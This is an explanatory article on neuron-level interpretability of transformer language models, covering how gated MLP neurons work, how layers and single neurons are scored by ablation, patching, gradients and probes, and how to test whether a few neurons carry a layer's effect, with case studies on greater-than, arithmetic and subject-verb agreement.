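# Neuron-level analysis after a layer-level signal: when it helps and when it misleads

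## Background: layers, neurons and the step from one to the other

Neuron-level analysis is the study of single hidden units in a neural network to explain a behaviour of the network by what those units respond to and what they contribute to the output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. Researchers have to reconstruct these computations after training because nobody writes them by hand, and they depend on billions of numerical weights set during training.

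A researcher usually picks a behaviour, finds that one layer of the model matters for it, and then looks inside that layer for the neurons responsible. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering in general as decomposing the network, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. They also warn that networks do not naturally divide into architectural components such as neurons and layers.

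Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons were the first units researchers interpreted, and that early work matched many of them to recognisable concepts. Researchers then found evidence that single neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, and much of the field moved to learned substitutes. Several groups, including Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, have recently argued for returning to neurons.

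Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. A competent model of English should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this pair and harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". They measure the behaviour as a logit difference, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A logit is the raw score that a model assigns to each possible next word before it converts scores to probabilities.

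### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

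The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. Let x be the residual-stream vector at one position, after a step that rescales it to a standard size. Each neuron i has three learned vectors as long as x: a gate vector gᵢ, an "up" vector uᵢ and an output vector wᵢ. The neuron's activation is

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x)

and the output of the whole block is

MLP(x) = Σ hᵢwᵢ

The dot products measure how far x points along gᵢ and uᵢ. The nonlinearity is SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. "Neuron" here means one such hidden unit, and its activation is the number hᵢ. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) follows the same convention, using "neuron" only for values that come after a nonlinearity and "unit" or "dimension" for any other coordinate.

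The activation can be negative. If gᵢ·x is 3, SiLU returns 2.86. The activation is then about 5.7 when uᵢ·x is 2 and about −5.7 when uᵢ·x is −2. In the second case the neuron adds the same vector with its sign flipped, so a neuron whose output vector raises "are" over "is" does the opposite. Strong activations of either sign generally need a positive gᵢ·x, because SiLU returns only small values for negative inputs. When gᵢ·x is −3, for example, SiLU returns −0.14, and the neuron contributes very little whatever the value of uᵢ·x.

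*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The neuron promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, the negative of its output vector. Someone who read the output vector with the usual sign would get the neuron's effect backwards. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The vector is fixed, and the text determines how much of it enters the residual stream and with which sign.

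According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron has 3 × 4,096 weights, so together they account for about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. The largest model in the family has 126 layers with 53,248 neurons each, or 6.7 million in total. Each neuron takes a new value at every token position, so a ten-token prompt to the 8B model produces almost 4.6 million activations.

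### Finding a layer that matters

A layer-level signal is any result showing that a layer carries information about a behaviour or affects that behaviour. Researchers can get one by several methods, which measure different things.

Ablation means removing a part's contribution and measuring how the output changes. For example, to ablate the MLP of layer 20, a researcher runs the model on "The parents", overwrites that block's output, and checks how far the are-minus-is difference falls. The replacement can be zero, the block's mean output over a set of prompts, or its output on some other prompt (resampling). The choice matters because the block may never output zero in normal use, and Ferrando and colleagues caution that such an intervention can push the model into unnatural states and spoil the analysis. Using the mean over an even mixture of singular and plural prompts disrupts the model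 less, because it keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, and discards what varies between them.

Activation patching is the same kind of replacement, but the new value comes from a carefully chosen run. The researcher records the block's output on "The parent", inserts it into a run on "The parents", and lets the rest of the model recompute. If the model now prefers "is", the block was carrying grammatical number, or something that changes along with it between these two prompts. Later layers also receive the patched value, so the method measures the total effect, direct and indirect. The researcher can also insert the plural value into the singular run to test whether the model then prefers "are".

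Direct logit attribution needs no intervention. The final residual stream is a sum of block outputs, and the unembedding is linear, so each block's share of a token's logit is the dot product of its output vector and that token's unembedding vector. In the agreement example, a block's score is its share of the logit for "are" minus its share of the logit for "is". The method takes little compute, but it requires holding the final rescaling step fixed, and it captures only a block's direct effect on the output. A layer that affects the output only through later layers can score close to zero.

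A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from a layer's activations. Here the property would be grammatical number (singular or plural). Training one probe per layer and testing each on new prompts shows in which layers the information is easy to read. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a probe's high accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the information.

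Principal component analysis (PCA) works without labels. It takes one layer's activations over many prompts, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction captures the most remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. If singular and plural prompts fall at opposite ends of one of these directions, the layer distinguishes them. The leading directions may equally track prompt length or topic, because PCA chooses directions by variance alone, whether or not they relate to the behaviour under study.

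This last method makes the term "component analysis" ambiguous. It can mean measuring how much each large part of a model (an attention head, an MLP or a layer) contributes to a behaviour, by ablation, patching or attribution. But some authors use it to mean PCA, where a "component" is a direction in activation space, a weighted mixture of all the coordinates. It is safest to keep "component analysis" for the first meaning and call the second PCA. The distinction matters because someone who looks for neurons after a PCA result has no evidence yet that the layer affects the behaviour, and starts from a direction that will usually have some weight on every coordinate.

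### Which coordinates have a claim to be read singly

Any vector can be written in many coordinate systems, so the 700th number in a list of 4,096 is not guaranteed to mean anything on its own. To interpret individual numbers, one wants a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with.

If a network only multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, its intermediate axes are arbitrary, because we could rotate the intermediate vector and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix without changing the function the network computes. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately makes the axes matter. For example, ReLU sets negative entries to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead.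 In a gated MLP, both the SiLU and the multiplication by uᵢ·x act on each coordinate separately, so the 14,336 hidden activations form a privileged basis. This is a reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful more often than random directions are, but it does not prove that any particular neuron is meaningful.

The 700th coordinate of the MLP's output is the sum of the 700th entries of 14,336 output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. No nonlinearity treats that coordinate separately before the sum joins the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through full matrices, so in theory one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's output.

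Contrary to the theory, some individual coordinates stand out in trained models. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions in the layer outputs of BERT, an early transformer, badly disrupted performance, although this altered less than 0.0001 percent of the parameters. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates reached extreme values. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and should be 3 if features point in random directions. The kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

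Elhage and colleagues then trained models with random rotations built in between the layers and the residual stream. These models did as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer does not need special axes in its residual stream. The main suspected cause of the special axes in ordinary models is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately, but Elhage and colleagues have not established this conclusively. The axes of the stream are therefore not wholly arbitrary, but having a few dozen oversized coordinates is far from having one concept per coordinate.

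Many studies that report on "neurons" looked at these other coordinates. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, lists Llama-3.1-8B as having 33 layers with 4,096 neurons in each. These 4,096 are the coordinates of the residual stream and include none of the 14,336 hidden units in each MLP. The extra layer is presumably the input embedding. Arora and colleagues note that earlier circuit studies used MLP outputs as the neuron baseline, and that switching to the hidden activations shrank their own agreement circuits about a hundredfold. Some of the older evidence against neurons therefore concerns coordinates that had little reason to be readable.

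Those comparisons tested the baseline against the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the best-known of the learned substitutes. An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It approximates an activation vector z as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than z has coordinates. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, so that only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, stands for one concept even where a neuron does not. The reconstruction is imperfect, and whatever it misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret. The case for SAEs relies on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, although Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP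 neurons*, expects this compression only in the residual stream.

### From the layer to the neuron

Since MLP(x) is a sum over neurons, the layer's direct contribution to the are-minus-is difference splits exactly into one term per neuron. But very different sets of terms can give the same total, so the total alone does not determine how much each neuron contributes.

Suppose the layer contributes 2 logits. One neuron might supply 1.8 of them. Alternatively, each of the 14,336 neurons might supply 0.00014, and switching off any one would have no measurable effect. It is also possible that 7,268 neurons each add 0.01 and the other 7,068 each subtract 0.01, leaving 2 logits after cancellation. The layer-level result is the same in all three cases, but only in the first does a single neuron account for most of it.

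Probes have the same problem in a different form. If each of 400 neurons has an average activation that differs between singular and plural prompts by a fifth of a standard deviation, with independent, normally distributed noise, the best cut-off on any one neuron classifies only 54 percent of prompts correctly. A probe that adds up all 400 gets about 98 percent. The layer clearly encodes grammatical number, but a search for a "number neuron" would find only weak candidates.

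Real models seem to fall between the extremes. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, though those neurons were generally related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its prediction loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. The count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share of all neurons fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. Those figures cover everything that goes into predicting ordinary text, and a single behaviour can need far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues reproduced agreement almost perfectly with around 200, though these were spread across many layers.

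## How the neurons of a layer are scored

A researcher who has found a layer that matters usually scores each of its neurons and studies the highest-scoring ones. Several scores are common, and they often rank different neurons highest. Some measure how much a neuron's activation differs between prompts, and others measure how much the neuron affects the output.

Take the agreement pair again. Let P be the prompt "The parents", S the prompt "The parent", and m the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Let d be the unembedding vector of "are" minus that of "is". If we hold the final rescaling step fixed, each unit of neuron i's activation adds wᵢ·d directly to m. Call this number the neuron's projection. Here are three made-up neurons from the same layer:

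| Neuron | Activation on P | Activation on S | Projection | Change in activation | Contribution on P | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

Neuron A ranks first by change in activation. It responds strongly to the plural noun, but its output vector hardly favours either verb. C ranks first by contribution, adding 3.0 logits in favour of "are". But it also adds 2.95 on "The parent", where "are" is wrong, so it cannot explain why the model switches verbs. B ranks first by change in contribution, and it does the most to make the verb agree with the noun. C is still useful for explaining what keeps "are" likely in general.

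### Scores that use activations alone

The simplest score is the difference in means, which is a neuron's average activation over a set of plural prompts minus its average over a set of singular ones. It needs no gradients or interventions, but it ignores the neuron's output vector, which is why A scores so high.

Another problem is that the scale of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. In a gated MLP the activation is proportional to uᵢ·x, so we could divide A's up vector by ten and multiply its output vector by ten without changing the model's output. A's activations would then be 0.4 and 0.1, a difference of 0.3, and B would rank above it with a difference of 0.5. The contributions in the table would stay the same.

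Another approach is to train a probe and rank neurons by the size of their weights. The probe estimates the probability that a prompt is plural as σ(b + Σθᵢhᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the score is |θᵢ|. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the units of recurrent translation and language models this way. Their "neurons" were coordinates of the hidden state, since these models had no transformer MLPs. They added two penalties to the probe's training loss:

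λ₁Σ|θᵢ| + λ₂Σθᵢ²

The λ₁ term drives most weights to zero and tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons, while the λ₂ term spreads the weight among them. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and their weights must sum to 1. The sum of squares is 1 if one neuron has all the weight, and 0.5 if each has half.

The ranking therefore depends partly on how the researcher sets the penalties. Dalvi and colleagues set both to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy on English part-of-speech tags from 94.0 to 93.4 percent. With both at 0.001, accuracy fell to 82.7 percent. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) automated the choice in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. Their search scores each pair of penalties by the gap in accuracy between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked fifths of the neurons, minus the accuracy lost to the penalties.

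Scoring neurons by probe weight favors those with small activations, because a neuron with activations ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect. A neuron can also have a large weight without carrying any information about the property. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of a signal for singular versus plural and the prompt's length, and another's is the length alone. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, so both neurons get weights of the same size, although the second can't distinguish singular from plural by itself.

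### Direct contribution to the output

The contribution score is hᵢ(wᵢ·d), and its paired version is Δhᵢ(wᵢ·d), the change in activation times the same projection. The score does not depend on the units in which activation is measured, and computing it takes only a forward pass.

The score depends on d. If d were the unembedding vector of "are" alone, a neuron that raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally would score well even though it doesn't affect the choice between them. Like direct logit attribution for whole blocks, the score misses effects that pass through later layers, so it suits late layers better than early ones.

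Real models contain neurons like C. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the same 12 neurons, each in a different layer, appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, and the researchers removed them by hand because they seemed unrelated to any particular task. The researchers had scored each neuron against a baseline of zero activation, which favours large constant contributions. Using a second prompt as the baseline cancels constant contributions.

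Arora and colleagues also score neurons on labelled prompts, using the probability that a neuron's attribution (its estimated share of the output) is higher on a random prompt with some property than on a random prompt without it. In their addition problems, the property can be that the answer ends in 7. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score does not depend on the size of the difference, so C would get a 1 if its contribution were always 3.0 on plural prompts and 2.95 on singular ones. They apply this score only to neurons already in a circuit, which excludes those with negligible contributions.

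### Changing each neuron in turn

The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to change its activation and run the rest of the model. For activation patching, the score is

Iᵢ = m(P) − m(P, with hᵢ set to its value on S)

This measures the total effect, as it does for whole blocks. Ablation uses the same formula with zero or a mean as the new value, and the choice can greatly change a neuron's score. If we count only direct effects, setting C to zero lowers m by 3.0, while setting it to 5.95, its mean over the two prompts, lowers m by 0.025. C therefore scores highest of the three neurons under zero ablation, but under mean ablation it scores far below B (0.20) and only slightly above A (0.015).

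Measuring each neuron's effect by patching takes a separate run of the model per neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Patching the neurons of a single layer takes far fewer runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 14,336 runs per prompt pair at one token position, or 4.3 million for 300 pairs. Even so, most researchers estimate the effects first and patch only the neurons with the highest estimates.

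Averaging over prompt pairs can hide a neuron's effect. If patching the neuron changes m by +0.4 on half the pairs and by −0.4 on the other half, the average is zero. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of their estimates for this reason. Testing neurons one at a time also misses cases where another neuron compensates for the patched one.

### Activation change times gradient

The gradient ∂m/∂hᵢ is the rate at which m changes as the neuron's activation changes. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the two prompts:

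(hᵢ(P) − hᵢ(S)) × ∂m/∂hᵢ, with the gradient taken on P

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every neuron in the model. For a neuron that affects the output only directly, the gradient is the projection, and the score equals the change in contribution (0.40 for B). For other neurons, the gradient also includes effects through later layers.

The method assumes that the rate stays constant between the two activations. Suppose that patching a neuron moves the input of a later neuron's SiLU from −6 to 2. The SiLU's output rises by 1.78, but its slope at −6 is about −0.012, so the gradient gives an estimate of −0.10, which is far too small and has the wrong sign. Kramár and colleagues found many similar misses in attention, where the softmax that sets the attention weights also has flat regions.

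They also identify a problem when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10 percent gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute scores, which requires one backward pass per layer. On a prompt pair about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing, it greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons in Pythia-12B, an open model. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects.

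Gradient scores that are too high are a smaller problem than scores that are too low, because researchers can find the overestimates by patching the top-ranked neurons, while underestimated neurons are left out of that step. To check for underestimated neurons, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining neurons and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

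### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path between the two activations instead of taking it at one end:

(hᵢ(P) − hᵢ(S)) × average of ∂m/∂hᵢ as hᵢ moves from hᵢ(S) to hᵢ(P)

In the SiLU example, averaging over ten steps that include −6 but not 2 gives 1.34, and a hundred steps give 1.73, against a true change of 1.78. If a researcher moved only one neuron and took enough steps, the result would equal the patching effect, but it would take more compute than patching. Moving many neurons together takes less compute, but each score then depends partly on how the other neurons change.

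Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, describes an early use of the method on single MLP neurons. Researchers scored how much each neuron in BERT contributed to filling in a missing fact, then kept the neurons that recurred across a set share of prompts and called them knowledge neurons.

The name covers several procedures, which Arora and colleagues compare. The formula above moves the activations. Conductance instead moves the model's input gradually from one prompt to the other, multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change during that step, and adds up the products. A third version, IG-inputs, also moves the input, but averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change. If a neuron makes its whole change of 1 in the first of ten steps, where the gradient is 2, and the gradient is zero in the other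 nine, conductance gives 2 and IG-inputs gives 0.2.

Without a second prompt, researchers can use zero as the baseline. The score is then based on the neuron's whole activation, and neurons like C rank highest. The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than whether the gradient is plain or integrated.

### RelP

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but changes how the gradient is computed. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats the divisor in the rescaling step, the σ(z) factor in SiLU(z) = zσ(z), and the attention weights as constants. This removes most of the nonlinearities. The method needs one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

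The product in the gated MLP remains, and without a correction its output would be counted twice. For example, a neuron with gᵢ·x = 3 and uᵢ·x = 2 has an activation of 5.7. Multiplying inputs by gradients assigns 5.7 to the gate side and another 5.7 to the up side, for a total of 11.4. RelP therefore halves the gradient at the product. Otherwise a path's score would double at every gated MLP and be 1,024 times too large after ten of them. Arora and colleagues prove that this half rule keeps the total score the same from layer to layer.

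Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 prompt pairs in which the model must work out who receives an object. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. But Kramár and colleagues found attribution patching much more useful on single neurons, perhaps because patching one neuron is a smaller change, so a straight line approximates its effect better.

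RelP can also misjudge neurons. Because it freezes the attention weights, it gives a neuron no credit for changing which tokens a later attention head attends to. It can also miss the effect of a gate opening. In the SiLU example, leaving the half rule aside, the true change is 1.78, but freezing σ at its value for an input of −6 predicts 0.02, and freezing it at its value for an input of 2 predicts 7.0. Jafari and colleagues take the gradient on the original prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes it on the altered one. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

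### Coordinates with enormous values

Scores based on activations alone are especially unreliable in the residual stream, where a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions. They studied cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, which splits into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

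Between one and five coordinates dominated this sum in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, early transformers with 768 coordinates. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied about 99 percent of the average similarity between random words. In its final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from that layer, similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the original similarities.

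Setting those coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. Their values varied mostly with punctuation and with whether a token came first in the text.

Massive activations differ from rogue dimensions, which can be large on most tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for single values that are above 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. The massive activations in that model occurred in two coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

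Massive activations are essential to the model but carry almost no information about the prompt. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting the same four to their means left accuracy at 68.94 percent. Massive activations thus behave like an extreme version of neuron C. They look crucial to every task under zero ablation, even though mean ablation shows that their variation hardly matters to any.

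Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs. Blocks near the end of the network cancel them. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP neurons that produce them have unusually large output weights. Because these neurons' gate and up vectors are nearly parallel, each activation grows roughly with the square of the input's projection onto one direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an existing explanation holds for only a few models, and that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether the massive values appear.

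Massive activations also distort principal components. When the first token's vector is much longer than the others, one direction dominates. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves that the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the vectors' total squared length, where M is the first token's squared length and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. If the first vector has length 100 and 99 others each have length 1, M is 10,000, R is 99, and the share is at least 99 percent. Subtracting the mean, as PCA does, barely helps, because the leading component then separates the first token from all the rest.

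An experiment on LLaMA3 8B confirmed that the first MLP's contribution to the first token concentrates the activations in few directions. When that contribution was removed, a measure of how evenly the activations spread over directions stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, where it normally drops to 0.02. A researcher who runs PCA on all token positions may therefore find a very strong component that only marks the start of the text.

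Large coordinates can still have a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models push the model towards predicting frequent words, and that the other dimensions counteract them when a rarer word fits the context. Such a coordinate could raise the probability of "are" because the word is frequent, even if it has nothing to do with agreement.

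### What standardising repairs

Standardising activations means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the arbitrary unit, makes probe weights easier to compare, and stops a coordinate from dominating a similarity measure or a principal component merely because its values are large. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought similarities closer to human judgments of word meaning in almost every layer they tested. Subtracting the mean alone did not work in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance.

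The result of standardising depends on which tokens supply the mean and standard deviation. If a coordinate reaches 2,500 on one token in a hundred and otherwise varies by about 0.5, its standard deviation is about 249, and standardising shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.002. Leaving out the first token and any other token with massive activations avoids this.

Standardising also magnifies small changes in neurons that are nearly constant. If A, B and C have standard deviations of 2.0, 0.25 and 0.02, their activation changes become 1.5, 2.0 and 5.0 standard deviations. C moves from last place to first, although its change still adds only 0.05 to the logit difference. B adds 0.40 but ranks below C because the standardised score still leaves out the projection.

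## Whether a few neurons carry the layer's effect

Neuron-level analysis is useful only if the layer's effect is concentrated, meaning that a small set of neurons carries most of it. If thousands of neurons share the effect, a ranking of the layer's 14,336 neurons will still have a top ten, but even a perfect account of those ten will explain almost none of the effect. Researchers can test for concentration before they interpret any neuron. Once they have a ranking, the test takes only a few extra runs of the model per prompt.

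### Faithfulness and completeness

The researcher ranks the layer's neurons on one set of prompts. On a second set, the researcher holds all but the top k neurons at their mean activations. If the behaviour persists, those k neurons are enough to produce it. In the reverse test, the researcher holds only the top k at their means. If the behaviour disappears, the rest of the layer cannot produce it alone.

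Two ratios turn these results into numbers:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average logit difference of the intact model, and m(∅) is the average with every neuron in the layer set to its mean. C is the set of top k neurons, so m(C) is the average when only those neurons vary, and m(C̄) is the average when only the layer's other neurons vary. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. The same formulas work for neurons drawn from all layers if ∅ means that every neuron in the model is set to its mean.

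Suppose the logit difference in favor of "are" is 4.0 in the intact model and 2.0 when the whole layer is set to its mean, so the layer's effect is 2.0 logits. If restoring only the top ten neurons raises the difference to 3.7, their faithfulness is (3.7 − 2.0)/2.0, or 0.85. If setting only those ten to their means leaves a difference of 2.9, their completeness is (2.9 − 2.0)/2.0, or 0.45.

When each neuron adds its own share independently, the two ratios sum to 1. In this example they sum to 1.30. The extra 0.30 suggests redundancy, where other neurons make up part of the loss when the top ten are missing. A sum below 1 means some neurons have their effect only in combination. Both ratios become unreliable when the layer's total effect is small. If that effect were 0.2 logits, an error of 0.1 in m(C) would change faithfulness by 0.5.

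A single value of k can mislead, so researchers plot both ratios against k. The table shows faithfulness for the three hypothetical cases described earlier, in each of which the layer contributes 2 logits, with neurons ranked from the most positive contribution to the most negative.

| How the layer's 2 logits arise | k = 10 | k = 200 | k = 7,268 | k = 14,336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron adds 1.8, the rest share 0.2 equally | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
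| All neurons add the same tiny amount | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 7,268 neurons add 0.01 each, 7,068 subtract 0.01 each | 0.05 | 1.00 | 36.3 | 1 |

In the last row, where k = 200, any other 200 of the 7,268 positive neurons would have done as well as the chosen set. The set still scores as a perfect small circuit, with a faithfulness of exactly 1 and a completeness of exactly 0, because the remaining positive and negative neurons cancel. Testing on new prompts would not reveal that the choice is arbitrary, since the chosen neurons do contribute. Continuing the curve past the point where it first reaches 1 would reveal it, as would comparing the chosen set with random draws from the positive neurons.

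### Greater-than and arithmetic

Two earlier studies show what neuron-level analysis can add. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They measured the total probability of later years minus that of the start year and earlier ones. This difference averaged 81.7 percent.

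To find the layers responsible, the researchers fed chosen parts of the model a version of the sentence in which the start year ended in 01. A part that normally raises the probability of years after 32 then raises the probability of years after 01, so the model makes more mistakes. The MLPs of the last four layers mattered most. When only those four MLPs and a few attention heads received the original sentence, and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the measure was still 72.7 percent.

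Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in the second-to-last MLP separately. Most had almost no effect. Together, the ten most important neurons, 0.3 percent of the layer, imperfectly raised the model's scores for later years and lowered them for earlier ones. Including more neurons made the cutoff sharper. Hanna and colleagues judged the match mainly from heat maps, so ten neurons are enough to give a recognisable greater-than pattern, but reproducing the whole MLP's effect takes more.

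Examining individual neurons also showed why no single neuron could produce the layer's effect. For a start year of 32, the model has to raise the probability of 45, but for a start year of 60, it has to lower 45 and raise 75. Each neuron can only scale or flip one fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the years. One such pattern cannot produce the right cutoff for every start year, but a sum of several can.

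Removing the directions that PCA found in the inputs to these MLPs hardly changed the model's performance. PCA had suggested a different explanation because it arranged the inputs along a curve in order of start year.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness directly, mainly in Llama3-8B, using arithmetic prompts such as "226 - 68 =". A circuit of whole MLPs and a few attention heads had a faithfulness of 0.96, and probes could read the correct answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards. They then patched the neurons of the later layers one at a time, kept the 200 with the largest effect in each layer, and set the rest to their means. Faithfulness stayed high with only these neurons, about 1.4 percent of each layer.

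That is still 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, and each of the four operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) needed its own list. About 45 percent of the important neurons for one operation were unique to it. If the researchers had pooled the operations, the neurons would have looked less concentrated than they are.

An automated procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to simple numerical patterns. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is strongly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many candidate answers, and the model picks the correct one because many neurons raise its score together. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons matched to one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points,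 from about 95 percent, and accuracy on other prompts fell less.

A single sum depends on far fewer neurons than arithmetic as a whole does. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their patterns fit the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off randomly chosen important neurons reduced accuracy much less.

Sums that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right, so a shortage of relevant neurons did not cause the mistakes. However, the matching neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer on the sums it got wrong. A layer-level result could not have distinguished a shortage of relevant neurons from a smaller total contribution.

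### Agreement and state capitals

Arora and colleagues ran the concentration test on all of Llama-3.1-8B at once, using four templates for subject-verb agreement. Some put another noun between the subject and its verb ("The secretaries near the cars"), and in one, the model must predict the verb inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). For each template, they ranked neurons on 300 training pairs, kept the top k, set all others to their means, and computed faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs.

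When measured with integrated gradients, the effect can be accounted for with a hundred times fewer hidden activations than MLP outputs. This is probably because a neuron that fires slightly changes nearly all 4,096 coordinates of the block's output, so an effect that comes from one neuron appears spread across thousands of coordinates.

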